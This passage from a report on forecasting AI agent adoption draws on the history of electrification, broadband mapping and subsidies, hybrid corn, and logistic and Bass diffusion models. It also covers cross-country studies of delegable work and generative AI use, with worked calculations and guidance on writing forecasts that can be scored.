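Low adoption may persist even after years of access. Masselus et al. (2024) revisited 41 communities in rural Rwanda up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half of the households were still unconnected, and electricity use had not grown.

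*Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) studies a national electrification programme in India that reached more than 400,000 villages. In the first phase, a village qualified only if one of its neighbourhoods had at least 300 people, so the paper compares villages just above and just below that threshold. It also compares districts that joined early with those that joined late. The programme increased average household electricity use by about 4 kilowatt-hours a month, or 13%. For villages near the threshold, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 2% in spending per person.

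The benefits depended heavily on village size. Burlig and Preonas estimate that full electrification would yield an annual return of 0% over 20 years in a village of 300 people, 13% in one of 1,000 and 33% in one of 2,000. Larger villages had lower costs per person and larger benefits, and the researchers saw signs of new businesses only in those villages. Reliability may matter too. *Benefits of Electrification and the Role of Reliability*, which followed Indian households from 2005 to 2012, associates a reliable connection with 17% higher income and a connection alone with 9.6%. The study was not an experiment, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of places that get reliable power.

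Lewis and Severnini point to credit as a reason American farms seem to have gained so much more, since federal programmes in the 1930s helped households buy appliances as well as connections. The contrast also comes partly from what researchers measured. The American benefits showed up in land values and barely at all in short-run incomes, so a survey of farm incomes a few years after connection might have looked as disappointing as the Kenyan one. Neither explanation supports a forecast that assumes heavy use will follow from access.

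### Broadband available, broadband bought, broadband used

Broadband statistics conflate three things that a forecaster needs to distinguish: whether a household could buy a connection (availability), whether it does (subscription), and whether someone in the household can do what they need to do online (skilled use).

Worldwide, availability is now the smallest of these obstacles. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimated in 2025 that 4% of people had no mobile broadband coverage, while 38% had coverage but did not use it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 74% of the world's population used the internet through any type of connection in 2025, leaving about 2.2 billion people offline. The share online was 85% in urban areas and 58% in rural areas.

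REA staff would have recognized the reasons people give for not subscribing. In a 2021 US government survey, 58% of offline households said they had no need for the internet or no interest in it, and 18% said they could not afford it. These answers are hard to interpret, because people who have never been able to afford something may say they don't want it. Lack of skill is a separate barrier. The US education department estimated in 2018 that 16% of American adults were not digitally literate, meaning they had no computer experience, failed a basic computer test or declined to take an assessment on a computer.

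### How the old US maps hid gaps

Until 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) mapped broadband by census block, the smallest area for which the US census publishes figures. If a company served, or could readily serve, one location in a block, the map counted the whole block as served. The resulting error was small in cities, where a census block is often a single street block, but could be much larger in rural areas, where a block can cover many square miles.

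Suppose a county has four blocks of 50 homes each, two in town and two in the countryside. A cable company reaches every home in the town blocks and one home in each rural block. Coverage under the old method would be 100%, although only 102 of the 200 homes, or 51%, could get a connection. The other 98 homes, all in the countryside, would not qualify for a subsidy limited to "unserved" blocks.

In 2018 the FCC reported that 24.7 million Americans lacked access to broadband. Microsoft estimated from the speeds at which people downloaded its software that 162.8 million were not using the internet at broadband speed. Errors in the FCC's coverage maps can't explain the whole gap, since many people could get broadband but didn't buy it, or had a fast line and a slow computer. But Microsoft found counties where the FCC reported close to 100% access and hardly anyone used the internet at broadband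 speed.

The map that the FCC introduced in November 2022 lists individual homes and businesses. Companies state which of them they can serve, and residents, local governments and others can challenge the claims. This removes the census-block error, though companies still count a location as served if they could connect it within ten business days of a request. The map therefore still records what companies say they can offer, and subscription must be measured separately.

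In 2024 the FCC used the new data to report that about 24 million people, including almost 28% of rural Americans, had no fixed broadband available, excluding satellite service. It had also quadrupled the minimum download speed that counts as broadband. The 2018 figure was similar, but that doesn't show that access stayed the same, because both the method and the definition had changed.

### What happened when a subsidy ended

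The Affordable Connectivity Program paid up to $30 a month towards an American household's internet bill, or up to $75 on tribal lands. More than 23 million households enrolled, about one in six. Congress did not renew the funding, so the FCC stopped taking applications in February 2024 and the programme ended on 1 June.

In an FCC survey shortly before the programme ended, 77% of enrolled households said they would have to change their plan or drop their service. Early evidence from one company suggests that far fewer disconnected than changed plans or found the money. Charter, a cable company with about five million enrolled customers, lost roughly 260,000 internet customers in the six months from April 2024, equal to about 5% of its enrolled customers. It attributed most of the loss to the end of the programme.

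The share who left could be higher, because Charter's total also includes new customers. Charter also offered some households free mobile service to keep them. Some customers who stayed may be cutting back on other things to pay the bill, which would not appear in Charter's accounts. Still, the result fits the Kenyan finding that people's stated intentions are a weak guide to how they will respond to a price.

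Federal support now leans towards construction. Lifeline, an older programme, takes $9.25 a month off the bills of low-income households, but in 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion for a programme that mainly builds networks in places without them. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the newer programme's preference for fibre-optic cable and told states to reopen the bidding to other technologies, including satellite. If GSMA's worldwide pattern holds here, many of the people the new networks reach will stay offline unless something else changes too.

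### Testing a comparison before using it

A comparison with electricity or broadband is useful only to the extent that the same cause of delay applies to agents. The first step is to name that cause, and the second is to look for current evidence that it affects agents. The third is to decide which kinds of findings can carry over. An order of adoption or a relationship between price and take-up may also hold for a new technology, but a date or a number of years seldom will. Finally, it helps to look for a case in which the same cause led to a different outcome, such as Kenya for someone who has read only about American farms.

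The cost per remote user passes this test in a changed form. Instead of building a mile of line, a provider has to make an agent work with a particular language, tax system or set of banks. If that costs $1 million, the cost per user is 20 cents for Region A's 5 million users and $50 for a language group with 20,000 users. General-purpose models already handle many languages to some degree, so the cost may be lower than for older software, but small groups still have fewer users to share it.

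Farmers needed irons and pumps as well as electricity, and users of AI agents likewise need digital services for the agent to act on. An agent cannot pay a bill online for someone whose bank has no online service, or reorder stock from a supplier who keeps records on paper. Users also need the skill to judge which tasks are safe to hand over and whether the agent has done them properly.

A developer's list of supported countries may mislead in the same way as the old census-block rule for broadband maps, because it marks a whole country as served if anyone there can sign up. To learn who can actually use the product, a forecaster would have to ask about payment methods, languages and the phones people own.

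The 20-year lag of American farms is no basis for forecasting the adoption of agents, because someone with a suitable phone and a data plan can start using one today, without waiting for a crew to put up poles. Agents also change from month to month. An iron bought in 1950 did much the same job as one bought in 1935, but a person who first tries an agent in two years will be trying a different product, perhaps a cheaper and easier one. That could shorten the lag, and it makes a refusal today weak evidence of a refusal later.

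Region B shows how much depends on choosing the right cause. Suppose its official coverage map is accurate and its figures are those in the table below. The last two rows come from the earlier estimates.

| Region B | People |
|---|---|
| Working age | 300 million |
| Within mobile coverage | 270 million |
| Use the internet | 180 million |
| Use generative AI | 36 million |
| Use agents | 3 million |

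Extending coverage to the last 30 million people in Region B would add some 330,000 agent users if they took up agents at the same rate as everyone already covered, about 1.1%. That estimate is probably too high, since newly connected households in Kenya used far less electricity than their neighbours. The evidence on appliances and skills is a reason to look further down the table, at how many users of generative AI also use agents. One in six does in Region A, compared with one in twelve in B. Matching A's rate would give B another 3 million agent users, nine times as many as extending coverage, and would require no new masts.

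## Estimating how far behind late adopters will be

The 20-year lag of American farms is a poor guide to agents, so a forecaster has to estimate the lag from recent figures on AI use. The usual method is to fit an S-shaped curve to those figures and find when the later region reaches a chosen level. The hard part is choosing the ceiling, the share of the population at which adoption levels off, because early figures contain almost no information about it.

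### The S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, when few people have seen them work. Growth is fastest around the middle and slows again once most of the people who want the technology have it. The logistic curve is the most common formula for this pattern:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^-(a + bt))

P(t) is the share of people using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling on that share, and b is the speed of adoption. The constant a moves the whole curve earlier or later, and e is about 2.718.

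Adoption grows at a rate of b × P × (1 − P/K), where P is current adoption and K is its ceiling. If K is 80% and b is 0.5 per year, adoption rises by 3.6 percentage points a year when it stands at 8%, by 10 points at 40%, and by 3.6 points again at 72%.

Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Once a forecaster has chosen K, two observations are enough to calculate a and b. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b, which is nearly nine years if b is 0.5 per year.

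### Hybrid corn in the United States

The classic use of this curve is *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which examined the share of corn acreage that American farmers planted with hybrid seed. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted a separate curve to each of 31 states and summarized each curve with three numbers: a start date, a speed and a ceiling. An area's start date was when it reached 10% of its ceiling. Four of his states show how much the three numbers can vary (the last column is calculated from the speed).

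| State | Start | Speed b, per year | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

North Dakota started only about four years after Iowa but levelled off at a much lower share of corn acreage. Georgia started 12 years after Iowa, and its curve reaches half of all corn acreage more than 15 years after Iowa's. Georgia's curve never reaches 90%, so there is no lag to estimate at that level.

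Griliches linked all three numbers to profit. The start date depended mainly on the companies that sold seed. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each growing area, and companies went first to places with a lot of corn close together, where selling was cheap. In the Corn Belt, salesmen visiting individual farms sold almost 90% of the seed, but farms in the South were too small and scattered for that. Southern farmers had no good hybrids to buy until the mid-1940s, so they may have looked slower to accept them than they were.

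Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where they stood to gain more. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explains that hybrids yielded roughly 15% to 20% more almost everywhere. A 20% increase adds 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 4 on land that yields 20. Yields before hybrids and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in adoption speed between states. Profit also affected the final level of adoption. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land, and their share levelled off at 30% to 60%.

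The same reasoning applies to agents. A $20 monthly subscription pays for itself after 40 minutes of saved work for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, and after 10 hours for someone whose time is worth $2. If the price is the same worldwide, we would expect adoption to grow more slowly and level off at a lower share where wages are low. Start dates may again depend on suppliers too. Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. By the second quarter of 2026, use had reached 40.6%, according to IT之家. A smooth curve fitted to South Korea's early figures would have missed that jump.

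Looking back on this work, Griliches noted that time in his curve was "essentially exogenous". The curve rises with time, and the formula doesn't include the reasons for the rise. A forecaster who expects a price cut or a better local-language model therefore has to change b or K by hand.

### The Bass model

The logistic curve has no launch date, because it never quite reaches zero however far back it goes. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model that starts from zero at launch:

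new adopters per period = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted so far and M is the number who ever will, so M − N is the number who have yet to adopt. p is the chance that one of them adopts in a given period without influence from earlier adopters, perhaps because of an advertisement or because an agent came with a new phone. q measures how much the chance of adopting rises as other people adopt. If p is zero, the formula becomes a logistic curve with speed q.

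Region B, the invented region, has 300 million working-age people and 3 million agent users. Suppose half of its working-age people will eventually adopt agents, so M is 150 million, and that p is 0.005 and q is 0.1 per quarter. The first term adds 735,000 new users next quarter and the second adds about 294,000. When Region B has 75 million users, the first term will add only 375,000 a quarter and the second will add 3.75 million. So while a region has few users, a bank or phone company that offers its customers an agent may matter more than word of mouth.

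The Bass model counts people when they first adopt a technology and assumes they never stop using it. Surveys and Microsoft's series count people who used the technology in a recent period, so the two counts would diverge if many people tried an agent once and gave up.

### Adoption lags and depth of use across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. This lag is measured from invention, so it is longer than the lag between a leading country and a later one.

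How far behind a country is depends on how much it uses a technology, as well as on when the technology arrives. Comin and Mestieri separate these two factors in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. They treat a technology's adoption curve as having the same basic shape in every country, shifted sideways by the delay before the technology arrives and vertically by the intensity of use. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates this with landline calls relative to national output, where the curves of countries as different as Japan and Malawi look roughly like shifted copies of one another.

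Comin and Mestieri found that adoption delays in poor and rich countries converged over the two centuries, while intensity of use diverged. For early technologies, Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), a blog post about the research, gives average lags of 130 years for mechanical spindles (dated to 1779) and 110 years for ships (dated to 1788). Delays account for a significant part of the growth in the income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity account for its growth in the twentieth. A later study of 31 technologies, *How do new technologies diffuse*, estimates an average lag of 41 years and puts intensity in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones.

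Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow the logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively each one is used. They also found that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by 4% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 17 years. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's result if gaps shrink as each technology spreads but newer technologies start with wider gaps.

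For agents, this means separately forecasting the share of people who use them and the number of tasks per user. Region B's users delegate 10 tasks a week and Region A's delegate 20, a ratio close to the 53% average. If Region B reached Region A's 5% adoption with no change in tasks per user, its people would still delegate only half as many tasks per head as Region A's. A logistic curve is a reasonable tool for forecasting the share of users but has less support for forecasting tasks per user.

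### When the South might reach 28.8%

Microsoft's estimates of generative AI use, which it derives mainly from Windows usage records, can illustrate the calculation. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South used generative AI. The South's figure was 15.4% one quarter earlier. The task is to estimate when the South will reach 28.8% if it stays on the curve through its two figures.

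With a ceiling of 100%, the steps are:

1. Divide each share by its distance from the ceiling. This gives 15.4/84.6 = 0.182 for the first quarter and 16.2/83.8 = 0.193 for the second.
2. Take natural logarithms, which are −1.704 and −1.643. The difference, 0.060, is the speed b per quarter.
3. Do the same for the target. 28.8/71.2 = 0.404, and its logarithm is −0.905.
4. Divide the remaining distance by the speed. From −1.643 to −0.905 is 0.738, and 0.738/0.060 is about 12 quarters.

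The South would therefore reach 28.8% in the second quarter of 2029, three years after the North. With a ceiling of 50%, the ratios become 15.4/34.6, 16.2/33.8 and 28.8/21.2. The speed is then 0.074 per quarter and the remaining distance is 1.042, so the South would take about 14 quarters to reach 28.8%. With a ceiling of 25%, it would never reach that level.

This estimate is less precise than it looks, because Microsoft rounds its figures to a tenth of a point. The South's rise of 0.8 points could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. With a ceiling of 100%, that rounding alone could put the estimate anywhere from 11 to 14 quarters. Using the South's average pace since the first half of 2025 gives about 13 quarters, and assuming straight-line growth of 0.8 points a quarter gives 16.

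### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Each ceiling below gives a different curve through the same two figures for the South.

| Ceiling | Speed b, per quarter | Next quarter | After one year | After three years | Quarters to reach 28.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.060 | 17.0% | 19.7% | 28.5% | 12 |
| 50% | 0.074 | 17.0% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 14 |
| 30% | 0.107 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 24.3% | 28 |
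| 25% | 0.138 | 17.0% | 19.0% | 22.6% | Never |

All four curves predict 17.0% for the next quarter, so the next figure won't distinguish between them. Even after a year they differ by less than a percentage point, and a change in Microsoft's method could easily shift the figures by more than that. Early on, fast growth toward a low ceiling looks the same as slow growth toward a high one. The ceiling noticeably affects the figures only once growth slows, and by then much of the forecast period is over.

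The estimated speed of adoption also depends on the choice of ceiling. On Griliches's yearly scale, the South's b is 0.24 with a ceiling of 100%, slower than hybrid corn in any of his 31 states. With a ceiling of 25%, it is 0.55, the same as for hybrid corn in Texas.

A curve can fit the data closely and still give an unreliable ceiling. Griliches chose each ceiling by eye, trying values until the plotted points formed a straight line. His curve for Louisiana fitted almost perfectly with a ceiling of 53%, and he set Mississippi's at 60%. Three years later, he expected adoption in the South to level off at about 70% to 80%. He explained that ceilings change when better hybrids appear or the market for corn improves, and AI agents are changing much faster than corn did.

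A forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling from data outside the adoption series. Microsoft puts internet access in the South at 65.7% and basic digital skills at 48.2%, which makes 50% a reasonable middle assumption. The ceiling could be higher, since both figures can rise and an agent that takes spoken instructions may require less skill. About 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates already use generative AI, so a high ceiling is possible, at least in a rich country. A ceiling of 25% would mean that most people with internet access in the South never used AI regularly enough to be counted as users.

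Another check is to run these four curves back to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They put the South's use of generative AI at between 5% and 8% then, when it must have been close to zero. Use must therefore have grown faster before Microsoft's series began than any of the curves allows. That could be an early sign of a low ceiling, or the first rush of users may have been unusual. Either way, it is a reason to treat 12 quarters as one possibility rather than the central forecast.

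For agents, the current level of adoption is uncertain too. The earlier estimates for Region B ranged from 0.5% to 2%. If its adoption doubled every year and stayed far below its ceiling, it would reach Region A's present 5% in 1.3 years starting from 2%, or 3.3 years starting from 0.5%, since each halving of the starting level adds a year.

### Percentage points, ratios and years

By the time the South reached 28.8%, adoption in the North would have risen further, so the South would still be behind. If both followed the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and the South's recent speed, the South would stay about 12 quarters behind.

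| | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 29% | 16% | 13 | 1.8 |
| Three years later | 45% | 28% | 17 | 1.6 |
| Six years later | 63% | 45% | 18 | 1.4 |
| Twelve years later | 88% | 78% | 10 | 1.1 |

The gap in percentage points widens for years and then narrows, the ratio falls throughout, and the lag stays the same. Someone could use these figures to argue that inequality was rising, falling or constant.

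Microsoft's real data cover an early stage of adoption, when growth is close to a constant percentage. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Growth rates this similar barely change the ratio between the two shares, but the gap in percentage points has widened because the North started from a larger share. Since the North is growing slightly faster, the South's lag is probably lengthening a little.

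The ratio, the gap in percentage points and the lag in years are useful for different questions, and none of them measures total exposure. The ratio is the best measure of whose experience dominates ratings and usage logs, because the mix of users stays the same as long as the ratio and the populations do. The gap shows how many more people in every hundred would be using AI if the South matched the North, so it suits questions about who is missing out. The lag is the most useful to a regulator deciding when a complaints system has to be ready.

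Lags are easiest to defend when both dates are in the past. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito calculated how many years earlier the United States had used a technology as intensively as each of 185 countries did. The same calculation is possible for Japan using Microsoft's series, in which 24.7% of working-age people there used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The North had the same rate in the second half of 2025, so Japan was seven or eight months behind. This estimate requires no assumption about an adoption ceiling. The method doesn't yet work for the South, because its rate of 16.2% is lower than any in the North's series.

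### Anthropic's forecast for US states

In January, Anthropic (2026) estimated that use of its chatbot per working-age person could become equal across US states in two to five years. The estimate rests on a model different from the logistic curve. It applies Anthropic's usage index to states and assumes that every quarter the logarithm of the index shrinks towards zero, its value at equality, by the same factor, β:

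ln(index this quarter) = β × ln(index last quarter)

If β is 1, gaps never close. The smaller β is, the faster they close. Comparing August with November 2025 gave a β of about 0.77. At that rate, 90% of the gap would disappear in a little over two years. States would then be nearly equal, though one that started at twice its proportional share would still be about 7% above it.

Random variation makes this method too optimistic. Anthropic works from a sample of conversations, so a state that looked unusually high by chance in August would probably look more ordinary in November even if nothing had changed. To correct for this, Anthropic predicted each state's August index from its mix of jobs, which sampling errors do not affect. This produced higher estimates of β, 0.86 and 0.89, and increased the estimate of the time needed to four or five years. Only the 0.89 estimate was statistically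 distinguishable from 1, and only at the loose 10% level.

Two months later, with data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the forecast to between five and nine years because states were converging more slowly. With only one more quarter of data, the new range overlaps the old one only at five years. The overlap is so small partly because neither range was designed to cover the likely outcomes. The March report's estimate is five years when larger states get more weight and nine when all states count equally, so the range reflects the effect of the method but not the uncertainty in the data.

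Even halving the gap in nine years would be fast compared with important twentieth-century technologies, for which Anthropic's benchmark β of 0.99 implies a halving time of about 17 years. But convergence within one rich country is poor evidence about the rest of the world. Over the same months, the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%.

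### Writing a forecast that someone can score

A good forecast names the population, the measure, the date and the probability. "The South will catch up in about three years" is impossible to score because it doesn't specify what the South is catching up with or who will measure it. A better forecast would be "There is an 80% chance that Microsoft's first published estimate of generative AI use in the Global South for the second quarter of 2027 will be between 18% and 21.5%." The words "first published" prevent an argument if Microsoft later revises the number. It also helps to specify what happens if Microsoft changes its method or stops publishing, for example that the forecast is void.

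The range should be wider than the 19.0% to 19.7% that the curves give for that quarter under the four ceilings. The curves all assume that the recent pace continues, and the extra width allows for rounding, new products and price changes.

For the longer term, a forecaster can assign a probability to each possible ceiling on adoption. For example, they might give 35% to a ceiling near 100%, 35% to one near 50%, and 30% to one of 30% or less. The South reaches 28.8% by the end of 2030 only under the first two, so the probability of reaching that level starts at 70%, and the chance of a slowdown might lower it to 65%. These probabilities are judgements, but writing them down lets other people see where they disagree.

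Once the outcome is known, a standard score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which it missed, with lower scores being better. A narrow range therefore scores well only if the outcome falls inside it or close to it. If the South's figure for 2027 turns out to be 17.5%, the range of 18% to 21.5% scores 3.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 8.5, while a narrower range of 19% to 20% scores 1 + 10 × 1.5 = 16. If the figure is 19.5%, both ranges contain it and the narrower one scores better, with 1 against 3.5.

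The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A 65% forecast scores about 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it does not. One result can be luck, so it takes a few dozen forecasts to show whether events given a 65% chance happen about 65% of the time.

Each score should also be compared with that of a simple straight-line forecast. Adding 0.8 points a quarter to the South's 16.2% gives 19.4% for the second quarter of 2027, in the middle of the curves' predictions. If the logistic forecasts don't beat that straight line over several rounds, the curve isn't improving the forecast. The ceiling will take longer to test. For the second quarter of 2028, the curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts 23.8% and the one with a ceiling of 25% predicts 21.2%, a difference that might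 show up in Microsoft's figures.

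## Predicting who will adopt late and who will use agents differently

To predict which groups will adopt late, a forecaster has to know what is holding each of them back, and a curve fitted to adoption data cannot show this. Some obstacles could disappear within months and others will last for decades, so adoption can grow at very different rates in two regions that have the same level today.

The checklist below applies to any population. Its last column is a rough judgement.

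| Cause | What to find out | How fast it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Delegable work | Which of their tasks an agent could do | Decades, unless agents themselves change |
| Electricity and internet | Whether they have a charged phone and a data plan | Years |
| Price relative to income | How many hours' pay an agent costs each month | Months |
| Language | How well current models handle what they speak | Months to years |
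| Skills | Whether they can instruct an agent and check its work | Years |
| Accounts and payments | Which banks, suppliers and offices an agent can reach for them | Years |
| Provider restrictions | Which products they are allowed to sign up for | Overnight |
| Trust | Whether they would let an agent act unwatched | Hard to say |

One missing item can be enough to stop someone, so removing a single obstacle may achieve little while another remains.

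### How much work agents could take over

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) presents an Agent Delegability Index that covers 146 countries and 2.3 billion workers. Its three-step calculation assumes the agents available to the public in October 2026, which can browse, write code and use a computer but have no body.

1. Two of Anthropic's models rated 18,796 task descriptions from a US occupational database. Each task got one of four levels: no useful role for an agent, step-by-step help, partial delegation or full delegation. Partial delegation means that an agent can do substantial parts of the task alone, but a person still has to do an essential step or check the result. Where the models disagreed, the lower rating counted.
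2. For each of 433 occupations, the researchers calculated the share of tasks at partial delegation or above, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks.
3. They averaged the occupations in each country according to how many people work in them.

| Countries | Work that is at least partly delegable | Work that is fully delegable |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 48.7% | 3.7% |
| Upper-middle income | 35.0% | 2.7% |
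| Lower-middle income | 28.3% | 1.8% |
| Low income | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| World | 35.2% | 2.5% |

These are shares of work, so 22.5% doesn't mean agents could replace 22.5% of workers. Full delegation is rare everywhere, and is most likely for tasks that the models estimate would take a person about 12 minutes.

Physical work is the main reason for the gap between rich and poor countries. The models flagged a physical barrier in tasks that make up 90% of agricultural work and 94% of work in elementary occupations, such as labouring. In agriculture, 17.4% of work is delegable, compared with 78.3% of clerical work. Each occupation has the same score in every country, so Burundi scores 14.7% and Luxembourg 63.5% because their people do different jobs.

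That assumption probably overstates how much work agents could do in poor countries, since a clerk who keeps paper ledgers, for example, can delegate little to an agent. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño point out that an earlier measure of who could work from home, built on the same US database, overstated the share in poorer countries because people there do the same jobs with fewer digital tools.

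The index's overall level is also uncertain. The more generous of the two models would have put the world figure at 51.4%. The stricter one rated 37.6% of a sample of tasks as delegable, but 56.8% when its instructions described it as a coding agent. People who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers gave the same rating 71% of the time and were more generous overall.

The ranking of country groups by their share of delegable work is more reliable than the estimated shares themselves. On average, a country ten times as rich as another has about 17 percentage points more delegable work. Replacing the US tasks with a European list of job skills narrows the gap to 11 points, but it is still clear.

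### Why the middle-income shortfall did not appear

Before running the main ratings, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño predicted that middle-income countries would use AI even less than their delegable work suggested. They tested this in 101 countries with data on Claude use per working-age person. They measured use and delegability in standard deviations from the average, then subtracted one from the other. The gap was only 0.06 standard deviations wider in middle-income countries than in rich ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

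Delegability and Claude use had a correlation of 0.86 across the 101 countries. Middle-income countries had less delegable work and less use than rich ones, roughly in line with the overall pattern. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño conclude that use has so far followed the kind of work people do.

But this test can only detect countries that depart from the overall trend. If prices or poor connections reduce use steadily as income falls, the reduction becomes part of the trend, and no group stands out.

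Despite the correlation, differences in delegable work explain only part of the gap in use between the United States and India. Delegable tasks make up 51.9% of American work and 27.8% of Indian work, a ratio of 1.9. In August 2025, Anthropic's usage index was 3.62 for the United States and 0.27 for India, a ratio of 13. If use were proportional to delegable work, India's index would have been about 1.9, seven times its actual value, so other causes must account for the difference.

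Low-income countries departed from the pattern, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. Their use and delegability were both below the rich-country level, but use was less far below. This may be an effect of the scale. Use can't fall below zero, and very heavy users such as Israel and Singapore stretch the scale upwards, so a country with almost no use can appear only moderately below average.

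### Does the kind of work explain low use?

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tested a similar explanation with different data. They scored the job mix of 141 countries by how much AI could help with each occupation, using International Labour Organization ratings. White-collar workers, whom they define as managers, professionals, technicians and clerks, hold 61% of jobs in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. They checked how well the job-mix score predicted three companies' figures on AI use. The table gives the share of the variation between countries that each measure accounts for.

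| | Claude use per person | ChatGPT use per person, by rank | People using any generative AI (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-mix score alone | 77% | 81% | 61% |
| White-collar share alone | 79% | 83% | 65% |
| Income alone | 84% | 87% | 60% |
| White-collar share and income | 86% | 91% | 67% |
| All three | 86% | 91% | 67% |

The job-mix score adds almost nothing to a model that already includes income and white-collar share. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the kind of work people do matters, because white-collar share also measures work and accounts for 91% of the variation in the score. Rich countries have more office jobs, so the effects of income and work are hard to tell apart.

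The paper's regressions roughly separate income from white-collar share. On average, a country ten times as rich as another has about 12 times as much Claude use per person. If the two countries have the same white-collar share, the richer one still has about five times as much. In Microsoft's count of users, by contrast, the share of people using AI is about 18 percentage points higher in a country ten times as rich, but only about seven points higher if the two countries have the same white-collar share.

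The kind of work people do seems to explain much of the gap in how many of them use AI at all, but less of the gap in how much they use Claude. This fits the delegability figures, in which delegable tasks make up a share of work about 1.6 times as large in high-income countries as in the rest of the world. That is not far from the Global North's 1.8-fold lead in AI use in Microsoft's series.

Comparisons within a country are useful because people there mostly face the same prices and can sign up for the same products. In the United States, Anthropic found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the differences in Claude use between states. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) found no clear link between income and use across Australia's eight states and territories. Western Australia has the highest output per head, much of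 it from mining, but its use was 68% of what its share of the population would predict. The Northern Territory, also rich by that measure, was at 12%, though that figure is based on only about 16 sampled conversations.

Jobs alone don't seem to explain the difference in AI use between women and men. Murugan and colleagues found that women's jobs suit AI better than men's in 126 of 138 countries, which would lead us to expect more use by women, but they cite studies in which women were less likely than men to use AI at work.

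Language has a smaller measured effect. Low-resource languages have little online text for models to learn from. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites a Microsoft study that found adoption 20% lower on average in countries where these languages dominate, after allowing for income, internet access and demographics. A country that would otherwise have 15% adoption would have 12%. This effect is too small to explain most of the gap between rich and poor countries, but it is evidence that work does not explain all of it.

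The more an adoption gap comes from differences in the kind of work people do, the less a forecaster should expect cheaper or better products to close it. Suppose delegable tasks make up 50% of work in Region A and 25% in Region B, and that adoption is proportional to delegable work. The difference in work then accounts for a factor of two in the fivefold adoption gap. Removing every other obstacle would raise B's adoption from 1% to 2.5%. At 10 tasks a week per user, B would reach 75 million tasks a week, still short of A's 100 million. Closing the rest of the gap would require people to change jobs, or agents to become useful for physical work.

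Agent adoption may depend more on the kind of work than chatbot use does. Lee and colleagues studied published instructions for agents and found that the occupations these instructions matched most closely lined up better with what AI can technically do than with where people use chatbots. They suggest that because setting up an agent takes effort, people do it only where it works, whereas they can try a chatbot with almost no effort.

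### Evidence on the other causes

Lack of mobile coverage now keeps few people offline. The price of a data plan and a suitable phone is a bigger obstacle.

Where wages are low, people have to work more hours to pay for a fixed subscription. Firms compare the price of an agent with the wage of the worker who would otherwise do the task. If an agent costs $3 to do an hour's clerical work, it saves money where clerks earn $20 an hour but loses money where they earn $2. But among businesses that already buy access to Claude, Anthropic found only weak signs that price mattered, and the most common tasks tended to be the more expensive ones.

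The best evidence on language comes from what people typed into a free Microsoft chatbot, which Daepp and Slaughter studied in 2024. People in Africa and Asia used English far more than the number of English speakers there would suggest. Daepp and Slaughter also compared each language's use with 15 models' scores on a multilingual test. People rarely used languages in which the models scored below about 65%, and the models averaged 41% in the five African languages tested. Those models are now old, and South Korea's jump in AI use after the release of a model that was better at Korean suggests that the language barrier can shrink quickly.

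Skill probably affects how much people get out of AI more than whether they try it. Across 117 countries, Anthropic found a correlation of 0.93 between the years of education needed to understand users' requests and the years needed to understand Claude's replies. This could mean that skilled users get better work from Claude, or that Claude matches the user's style. The Decoder reports a later Anthropic finding that people get better results the longer they use Claude, which would put latecomers at a disadvantage for a while even with the same product.

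Agents can lack access to the right accounts in rich countries too. The raters in the delegability study thought that 64% to 74% of office work, depending on the type of job, relied on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. An employer can fix this by connecting its software to the agent, but people who deal in cash can't.

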